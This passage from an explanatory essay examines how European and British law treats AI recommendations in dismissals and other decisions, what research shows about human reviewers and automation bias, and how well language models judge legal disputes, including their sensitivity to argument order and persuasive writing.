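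The EU's Court of Justice made that much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates credit scores. TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts that a bank refused a woman known as OQ a loan because of her score, and she asked SCHUFA to erase data about her. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted the information, and said it only supplied scores to lenders, who made the decisions. When the data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, she sued, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice.

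The judges read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, such as a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically. The remaining question was whether the score itself affected OQ significantly, given that the bank still had to act on it. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

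This reasoning deals with the word "solely" by treating the earlier score as the decision. A bank employee may have approved the refusal, but no person had any part in producing the score, which in practice had already determined the outcome.

The judges also worried about a gap in the law. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their reasoning that if the score were only a preparatory step, "there would be a risk of circumventing Article 22". SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have had no duty to explain an automated decision, while the bank that refused OQ might not have known how the score worked. OQ could have asked both without getting an explanation from either.

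After the judgment, both the lender and the maker of a score can have duties under Article 22, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The judges also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether a German exemption was valid, so OQ did not win outright.

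The judges did not define "strongly". As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, their conclusion rested on a factual finding about how banks behave, and a lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score is an easy case. An employer whose managers follow the tool in seven cases out of ten would be a harder one. The rate of agreement can't settle the question alone, because a careful manager and an accurate tool should agree on most clear cases. It would be more useful to know what Carla does when the tool's recommendation doesn't fit the logs.

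It is also uncertain how far the judgment applies within an ordinary company. The judges were worried about a gap that arose because SCHUFA and the bank were separate. If Carla's employer runs the tool itself, Ben can direct all his questions to one organisation, so that argument is weaker. The argument from effects is still as strong, because a recommendation to dismiss Ben that his managers almost always follow affects him at least as much as a credit score affected OQ. A court would need a good reason to treat it differently.

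### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Drivers for the taxi platforms Uber and Ola tested how Article 22 applies to work. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and those drivers asked for the data behind the decisions. Uber replied that its software had flagged possible fraud and that members of its risk team in Krakow had then investigated each case by hand. A lower court accepted in 2021 that this was meaningful human intervention.

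On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and there was no example of the team contacting a driver after a temporary block and using that conversation to decide whether the account stayed closed.

Uber lost because it described the Krakow staff's review in general terms and couldn't show what the reviewers had contributed to these particular cases. The court did not find that they had done nothing. In *Alom*, a tribunal had heard the manager explain himself and believed him. A company that relies on a distant team may have no such witness, and a record that someone clicked "approve" would give a court little evidence of what that person contributed.

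In the case against Ola, decided the same day, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. The court also treated using these profiles to allocate work as automated decision-making. So Article 22 can cover a series of small decisions that aren't rulings on disputes, if together they affect someone's income enough.

The Uber drivers did not get their explanations immediately after winning in court. The court had ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union, ADCU. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that Uber could not use trade secrets as a reason to refuse. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties,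 plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

### What the person affected can demand

If an AI recommendation counts as the decision under Article 22, the organisation must tell the person that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can also put their side of the case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. These rights would give Ben notice, reasons, a hearing and a review. They would help him little if the reviewer were another Krakow team, so whoever hears his challenge needs the authority to change the result and enough time to look at the evidence.

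The Court of Justice explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of which personal data the system had used and how. Giving her a formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

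An employer using a language model could try to meet this standard by rerunning Ben's case with one fact changed, for example by adding a message in which he warned Ana about the new code. If the recommendation changes, Ben can use that in his challenge. But the model may give different answers even to identical prompts, so a single rerun proves little. The employer also shouldn't just ask the model to justify its recommendation, because a fluent justification written afterwards may not describe what produced the recommendation.

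Newer laws give some of these rights even when a decision isn't fully automated. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps such as Uber's, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, workers generally can't rely on these rules against a private company until the national law is in place.

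The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including those meant for decisions on dismissal or promotion, as the basis for a decision with significant adverse effects. This would help Ben even if Carla had reviewed the recommendation carefully. It is doubtful, though, that he could use the right before 2 December 2027. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for such systems until then, and the right depends on the same high-risk classification. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, unless they profile people. This exemption is somewhat at odds with the SCHUFA judgment, which treated a supposedly preparatory step as the decision.

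Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required online platforms to let users complain when a platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts. Small firms are mostly exempt. The platform may make the original decision automatically, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which cannot be made solely by automated means. Supervision is a rather weak requirement, because one employee could supervise thousands of complaints without judging any of them.

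Britain has moved the other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. The new rules, in force since February 2026, generally allow significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment because it came after Brexit, so they may consider what Carla did without treating the recommendation as a separate decision. If the result is a dismissal, *Ramphal* also applies.

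California has adopted a human oversight requirement for workplace discipline and dismissal, according to Employment Law Solicitors' *AI Disciplinary Decisions* (2026).

### Will Article 22 change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would make clear that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter a good deal to employers, who can nearly always find a manager to decide a disciplinary case and so struggle to argue that automation is necessary.

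The digital rights group EDRi welcomed the member states' early compromise on the proposal because it appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Two weeks earlier, the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form in December 2026.

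### Carla's case, one change at a time

Suppose the failed release was serious enough for Carla to consider dismissal. She reads the logs, meets Ana and Ben, and writes a note concluding that Ben hid his late change. She opens the AI tool's recommendation only afterwards, finds that it matches her conclusion, and dismisses Ben. The decision is hers under both *Ramphal* and Article 22, and the note helps her prove it.

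If she reads the recommendation before the logs, the decision is probably still hers, as long as she tests one against the other. But she won't have a note written before she saw the recommendation to prove that the decision was hers.

Suppose Carla's note said that Ben had made an honest mistake, but the tool then recommended a finding of deceit and her letter to Ben adopted it. If the tool led her to a message she had missed, she can explain the change. If she had the same evidence throughout, a British tribunal would have reason to ask the question Serota asked about Goodchild. Article 22 would help Ben less, because Carla did examine the case and a court might well accept her involvement as meaningful.

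If she never opens the logs, she is in the position the Amsterdam court said Uber's reviewers were in. The AI's recommendation is then effectively the decision, even though she signs it.

Suppose Carla, a manager, spends a full day on the file, but company policy requires a director's approval before she can depart from the tool's recommendation, and directors almost never give it. Her work is very unlikely to affect the result. Under the SCHUFA court's reasoning, there is a strong case that the recommendation itself is the decision, even though she reviewed the file conscientiously.

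If the penalty were only a first written warning, Ben would have less legal protection, even if the tool played the same part in the decision. A warning may not affect him significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, although it might if it cost him a bonus or put him one step from dismissal. In Britain he couldn't claim unfair dismissal, because he would still have his job. Carla could then adopt the tool's judgment wholesale, and Ben might have no legal remedy beyond whatever appeal his employer's procedure gives him.

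In a final variation, a personnel adviser replaces the chatbot, reads the file and tells Carla that Ben is lying. Article 22 no longer applies, because a person made the assessment. *Ramphal* applies directly, and if Carla dismisses Ben on the adviser's word without weighing the evidence herself, he has a better-established legal argument than if she had relied on the chatbot.

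## Does a human reviewer change the outcome?

Most rules on AI decisions rely on a human reviewer. The courts that ruled on Uber's account closures and Robin Ramphal's dismissal asked whether a person had really made the decision, but did not have to consider whether that person improved it. Carla could spend a full day on Ben's file, satisfy both courts and still sign a warning the tool should not have proposed.

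The best experiments on reviewers concern hiring and criminal justice, so applying them to a quarrel between colleagues takes some guesswork.

### Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. For example, Carla might sign a warning that the tool recommended for Ben although the logs point to Ana, or she might not notice that the tool's timeline leaves out Ana's test records. The report links the bias to a preference for mental shortcuts and to a belief that the system's judgment is better than one's own.

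Lack of time makes shortcuts more attractive. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, *Green*). Carla may handle three complaints a year, but a central team that clears fifty drafts a day has about ten minutes for each.

Reviewers also need something to compare the recommendation with. If Carla sees the tool's summary but not the messages behind it, she can do little more than check the summary for contradictions. Uber's reviewers in Krakow were similarly limited because nobody spoke to the drivers.

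Disagreeing with the system often takes more effort than agreeing, as it did for the recruiting team that Lee and colleagues described. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) discusses rules that require reviewers to get approval for an override, which adds to the effort. A busy reviewer who is unsure about a case then has a practical reason to agree.

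Sometimes the tool has also defined the question before the reviewer opens the case. In a philosophical paper, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that AI systems turn merit into a score and risk into a probability before anyone makes a final decision. In *Invisible judgments*, the US judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) argues that every ruling rests on many small judgments about framing and assumptions, which a badly designed AI tool can hide. If Carla's tool presents the case as a question of whether Ben hid his change, she may answer that question carefully and never ask why one person could approve a release alone.

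### Biased hiring recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington experiment, analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States recruited online to screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth résumé described work in a different occupation.

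The first round had no AI recommendations. In later rounds, participants saw simulated recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased at rates based on real language models, or so severely biased that only one racial group received any.

Without AI, participants chose a white majority for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants for those jobs, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. In one such condition, the AI favoured white applicants for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

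A low opinion of the tool only partly protected participants from its influence. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, those who saw only non-white applicants recommended for high-status jobs were still 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants than without AI. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are meant to remain aware of the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", as *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) quotes it, but a reviewer who knows about this danger and distrusts the tool can still follow it.

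As a possible remedy, Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses response speed to measure how closely people associate race with social status. Workplace bias training often includes similar tests. Taking the test first raised the selection of applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes by up to 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The test also had no reported effect on how closely people followed the AI. It may have weakened stereotypes a little without making people better at reviewing the AI's recommendations.

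The experiment probably overstates how often Carla would accept a wrong recommendation. The four main applicants were about equally good, so participants could choose the ones the AI recommended without ignoring contrary evidence. The bias appeared only in the pattern of recommendations. In Ana and Ben's dispute, the logs may contradict the tool. But when the evidence is evenly balanced, as it often is when two colleagues give different accounts of a conversation, Carla would be in much the same position as the participants.

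### Judges and algorithmic advice

Research on judges is less worrying. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court decisions. The trial covered 1,891 bail cases, and judges received a score called the Public Safety Assessment in some of them but not in others. Judges who saw the score's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of error about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them.

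The trial also allowed a comparison between the score alone and judges who decided without it. The score made more mistakes and was harsher than necessary in recommending cash bail. Having judges review the score therefore probably led to better decisions than applying it automatically would have.

In another study in the review, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that only some judges improve on an algorithm. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although this predicted misconduct poorly. The detailed comparison covered only 62 judges, but it suggests that reviewers help when they have relevant information that the tool lacks and can distinguish it from irrelevant detail.

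*Man and machine* concludes that judges have not relied too heavily on these tools. This may not hold for an AI system that writes a polished explanation, because most of the research concerns simple risk scores. Bail decisions also depend on predicting what a defendant will do, whereas Carla must determine what Ana and Ben did. She has less time and training than a judge, but she may know both engineers and can ask them questions, which the hiring participants could not do.

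*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a larger trial, which randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group received a language-model assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. A second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The control group took only the general course. JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and searched a collection of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes.

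In nearly 60% of their prompts to JudgeGPT, the judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked it to carry out something they had apparently already decided. In another fifth, they handed over substantive work that courts tell judges to keep, including assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input from the judge. These figures are shares of prompts, so they don't mean that JudgeGPT decided a fifth of the cases.

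Districts with more judges in the trained group closed more cases, about 6.3% more at the median level of exposure, and their appeal rates did not rise. Mehmood and colleagues take the appeal rates as a sign that the quality of decisions did not fall. This is fairly weak evidence, because people decline to appeal for many reasons, including cost, and higher courts have not yet had time to reverse many of the decisions. The researchers also built the tool they were evaluating. The trial did not give judges deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how much wrong advice they would have caught.

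### The withdrawn orders in Mississippi and New Jersey

Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after their staff had used AI. On 20 July Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. His law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025) reports that an intern for Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research, and that the resulting order contained invented quotations. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented statements to defendants.

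According to FedScoop, both judges explained that staff had entered the drafts on the court's public record before anyone reviewed them. Yet both judges had signed the final rulings (The Washington Times, 2025). The usual review didn't take place, which differs from automation bias as psychologists study it, where a person looks at the output and trusts it too much. The litigants found the errors, as the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* notes. They could do so because court orders set out their reasons and sources in public. Ben would have much less to check in a two-paragraph warning letter.

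The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the judges' different remedies. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites. Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions and added levels of review. Printing the cases is a good way to expose invented ones, but someone still has to read them to check whether they support the ruling.

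Many more judges use these tools without such public trouble. In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University asked 502 randomly selected federal judges about AI, and 112 replied, according to LawSites' *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Of those who replied, more than 60% had used it in their work at least once. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that about 22% used it weekly or daily and a third let their staff use it. Because most of the judges didn't reply, the true figures could be quite different.

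### Green's critique of oversight policies

In a paper revised in 2022, Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. He isn't reassured when people override the algorithms, because they often override correct advice. A prominent risk score may also lead a judge to give more weight to risk and less to the defendant's liberty, even if she doesn't follow the recommendation.

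*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a study of public opinion, gives some support to his worry about false reassurance. In two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People generally see machines' decisions as less fair than those of human judges, but this gap disappeared in at least some comparisons when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants rated fairness rather than accuracy, so a reviewer who never catches a mistake might reassure them just as well.

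The bail research is the best counterevidence to Green. Judges often departed from the recommendations, some outperformed the algorithm, and the score alone would have done worse. The general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong. A human reviewer can also learn things that nobody put into the system. If Ben tells Carla that he phoned Ana about the late change, Carla can check his phone records, but a tool that has only the written file has no information about the call.

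But this reply does not justify a policy that merely requires a human to be present. Some judges in the same research performed worse than the algorithm, and such a policy does not distinguish them from the judges who performed better. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the system. The evidence requirement would also suit private employers, and it seems right whichever side is right in the wider debate.

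### How review can add errors as well as remove them

A reviewer can correct a wrong output or overturn a correct one. Suppose an AI tool decides 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100. Reviewers correct 20 of the errors but also wrongly overturn 18 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 98 errors, two fewer than without review.

The general formula is:

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs that they overturn. In the example, *e* is 0.1, *c* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.02, which gives 0.08 + 0.018 = 0.098, or 9.8%.

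Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. The reviewers in the example are ten times as likely, so they barely help. If the AI improves and is wrong in only 1% of cases, reviewers must be more than 99 times as likely. If they kept overturning wrong and correct outputs at the same rates as before, they would increase the number of errors in 1,000 cases from 10 to about 28.

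The formula assumes that overturning a wrong output produces the right one, but Carla could reject a mistaken warning for Ben and then give Ana an equally mistaken one. It also gives all errors equal weight, although dismissing an innocent person is usually worse than letting a guilty one off with a warning. An employer might reasonably accept a few extra lenient mistakes to avoid one wrongful dismissal.

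### Why the override rate is not enough

Organisations often record how many recommendations their reviewers override, because overrides are easy to count. In the invented example, reviewers override 38 of 1,000 outputs, but the table shows that this figure provides little information.

| Invented case, per 1,000 decisions | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Overrides | Errors left |
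|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 100 | 20 | 18 | 38 | 98 |
| Good AI, excellent reviewers | 38 | 38 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewers | 380 | 38 | 0 | 38 | 342 |

All three organisations would report an override rate of 3.8%. A manager who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether the AI was usually right or the reviewers weren't properly checking its work. A high rate would be just as ambiguous, since the reviewers might be correcting the AI's mistakes or introducing their own.

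In many disputes, the truth never comes out. A bail judge may later learn that a released defendant committed another crime, but Carla may never find out whether Ben meant to hide his change. An organisation can still test its reviewers by planting errors. It takes old or invented cases in which the evidence clearly settles the matter, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into the reviewers' ordinary work. The share that reviewers catch is an estimate of *c*. Planted cases with correct recommendations give an estimate of *w*. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them.

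Once an organisation knows *c* and *w*, it can also use its override rate to estimate how often the AI is wrong. If *o* is the override rate, then:

e = (o − w) / (c − w)

In the example, this gives (0.038 − 0.02) / (0.2 − 0.02) = 0.1, which matches the AI's 10% error rate. The method doesn't work if reviewers overturn right and wrong outputs at nearly the same rate, because *c* − *w* is then close to zero. The organisation has still learned that its reviewers can't tell good recommendations from bad ones.

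Testing whether reviewers catch the tool's errors takes more than a handful of planted cases. If reviewers catch 4 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 44%. If they catch 20 out of 100, the range narrows to between about 13% and 29%. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones, because a reviewer might spot a recommendation that names the wrong employee and still miss a timeline that omits one message. Reviewers should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which cases are planted, and the organisation must remove those cases before anyone receives a letter about them.

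Wilson and colleagues built a simpler check into their hiring experiment by including a plainly unqualified applicant. Participants chose that applicant in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), and the researchers excluded those rounds. Because the AI never recommended that applicant, the check measured attention rather than resistance to bad advice. Still, 15% is a high failure rate for such an easy test, and an employer would not normally know to exclude those decisions.

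### Which designs help

A reviewer who forms her own view before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In areas of law he knows well, Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas sometimes decides the case first and then has AI draft the ruling, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). The idea has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before they accepted AI advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people the AI's explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which may be why software companies rarely build them. The task was about the nutritional content of meals, so the result supports the general method more than any particular use of it in disputes.

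Deciding first has drawbacks. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and *Man and machine* lists experiments in which judges did this. If Carla writes down that Ben is guilty, she may dismiss a good point in his favour from the tool. She could reduce this risk by also writing down what evidence would change her mind. Rodriguez's method has another weakness, because a judge who leaves the drafting to AI may never discover that his reasons don't hold together. Jeanniot, the Quebec arbitrator, said he too had reached his own view first, but he still issued an award with five false references.

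Training can change how people use a tool, at least for a while. In Pakistan, judges trained to use JudgeGPT asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, which are hard to verify, and more often had it improve or summarise text. They also used it far more, with about 212 extra prompts per judge compared with 25 for those who took only the general course. An employer that trains its managers well should therefore expect them to use AI more in disputes, and needs to check that the extra use stays within the tasks it taught.

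The extra work required to disagree is easier to change. If Carla must give a reason for rejecting the recommendation, her employer can also require one for accepting it, with a reference to the evidence that persuaded her. She might still write something empty, such as "agree with analysis". But if the form requires her to identify the log entry that shows Ben hid the change, she has to open the logs.

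## How well do AI systems judge between people?

Reviewers have less to catch if the tool is rarely wrong, so an employer also needs to know how well the tool judges. Judging well takes several abilities, and a tool can have some without the others. Carla's tool might state the company's rules perfectly but give a different answer when she runs the same file twice. It might be consistent but favour whichever engineer's account comes first. It might also reason well from the file but fail to detect that Ana's test records are missing. Researchers have tested knowledge of rules most thoroughly and have barely tested the ability to detect missing evidence.

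### Following the law

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a language model an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in a study by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. They reused that study's materials, which were adapted from a case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military chief of aiding atrocities by an army he supplied. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help at the crimes.

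Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent that judges received and the character of the defendant. Some judges received a real precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed towards reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later helped to lead a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. His character was supposed to be irrelevant to the legal question.

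Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 times for each of its four versions. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. In contrast, 40% of the judges did so, compared with 91% of the law students in an earlier repeat of the experiment. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons. The 31 judges had an hour for the task, and three of them reached a result that contradicted their own reasoning, which GPT-4o never did.

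The second experiment used a car accident, which is closer to most judges' work than a war crimes appeal. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had decided in a study by Klerman and Spamann. A passenger's damages for pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied.

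A judge sitting in Wyoming had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which favours the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. They varied the legal standard, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

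GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 52% of their decisions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older models ranged from 50% to 92%. GPT-4.1, one of the worst, was always right under South Dakota's standard and always wrong under Wyoming's rule, so it in effect chose the state where both people lived, regardless of what the law required.

These are strong results, and companies have released newer models since. But in both experiments the model received the main facts and only had to apply the law to them. In Ana and Ben's quarrel, most of the work is finding out who told whom about the late change. GPT-5's perfect score on choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law is no evidence that it could find that out.

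### Is stricter rule-following better judging?

A Washington Post article, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the first experiment showed "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Legal scholars have argued over that question for about a century. Formalists think judges should apply the rules whatever the result. Legal realists say judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and many realists think the law works better because they do.

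Posner and Saran tend to think GPT-4o judged worse than the professional judges, mainly because it decided like the students, and few people think students make better judges than professionals. This is a weak argument, because inexperienced people can still be right about a case with a clear rule. It also applies poorly to newer models. When they repeated the war crimes experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, the model was closer to the students than to the judges, but not much like either. Its rate of upholding convictions differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60.

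The car accident gives a better defense of the judges. Sympathy for one party had no clear effect on them, but they seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied Kansas law, although the law required it in 46% of their cases. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps, and the Kansas court struck down its own in 2019, shortly after the judges took part. Judges who avoided the cap were therefore uneasy about a rule the state's highest court also found wrong. Posner and Saran add that South Dakota's standard may allow a judge to depart from the law of the shared home state, so some of the supposed errors there may have been legitimate.

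The judges in the war crimes case are harder to defend. They upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards reversal than when it supported conviction. No theory of wise discretion explains that, though it may just be chance in a small sample. It is more troubling that the judges didn't mention sympathy, because a party can't challenge a reason that the judge leaves out.

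An employer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose company policy requires a written warning for anyone who approves an untested release, and Ana skipped the tests because her manager, Carla, had ordered her to ship by noon. An AI tool that applied the policy strictly would recommend a warning, which would be unfair. But if Carla let Ana off because they were friends, the strict tool would have been better for Ben, a colleague who isn't Carla's friend. Carla's exception is defensible if she can write down the reason for it and would apply it to Ben too.

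Asking an AI system for this kind of discretion may not produce it. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It still treated the two defendants alike, but it no longer measurably followed the precedent. An employer who adds "be fair as well as consistent" to a tool's instructions could similarly make the tool less predictable without making it fairer.

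### The same case twice

GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 25 runs of every version of the car accident case. Cases that divide experts are a harder test of consistency. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of a set of legal disputes, even with their randomness setting at zero.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested more recent models on 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, drawn from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Then 20 models or model set-ups acted as judge, each given the facts and one argument from each side.

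When the study reversed the order of the parties and arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. In eight of the 20 set-ups, the decisions significantly favored either the first party or the second. In the other 12, the changes had no consistent direction.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its usual answer when it was given the facts without any arguments. If that figure is *c*, two identical runs should disagree at a rate between 1 − *c* and 2*c*(1 − *c*). The lower rate applies if all the variation comes from a few cases where the model gives each answer half the time, and the higher rate applies if the variation is spread equally over all cases. The table compares this estimate with the effect of reversing the order.

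| Model acting as judge | Usual answer, no arguments | Disagreement expected between identical runs | Winner changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 97% | 3–6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 93% | 7–13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 92% | 8–15% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 88% | 12–21% | 24% |
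| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 28–40% | 58% |

The comparison is rough, since adding arguments may make a model more or less stable. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer far more often than chance would explain, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes could all be due to chance. If Carla pastes Ana's account above Ben's, the order could decide a close case with some tools and make little difference with others. She can check by running the file in both orders.

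### The better advocate

The quality of the writing also affected the verdicts. Suttle and Lillis counted how often each advocate won, whichever side it argued. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, whereas each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. When they paired the strongest advocate with the weakest, the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI favoured the strongest in roughly 66% to 79% of trials.

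A judge should respond to good arguments, so this is a fault only if the winning advocates merely wrote more persuasively, rather than finding better legal points. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. The summary helped them slightly in all eight direct comparisons, so legal content had some effect, but too little to explain the gap between advocates. The study has no figures for human judges on the same arguments, though skilled lawyers presumably win more often before them too.

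In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle said that people can't treat these models as "objective analysts of law or facts". In a workplace dispute, a persuadable model could give an advantage to whoever has the better chatbot. If Ana drafts her complaint with a strong paid model and Ben types his reply on his phone, a tool that compares the two documents may favour Ana for reasons unrelated to the release.

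A low persuadability score wasn't always a good sign. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but reversing the order changed its answer in more than half of the trials, so it probably couldn't tell the better argument from the worse one.

### Ana and Ben ask the same chatbot

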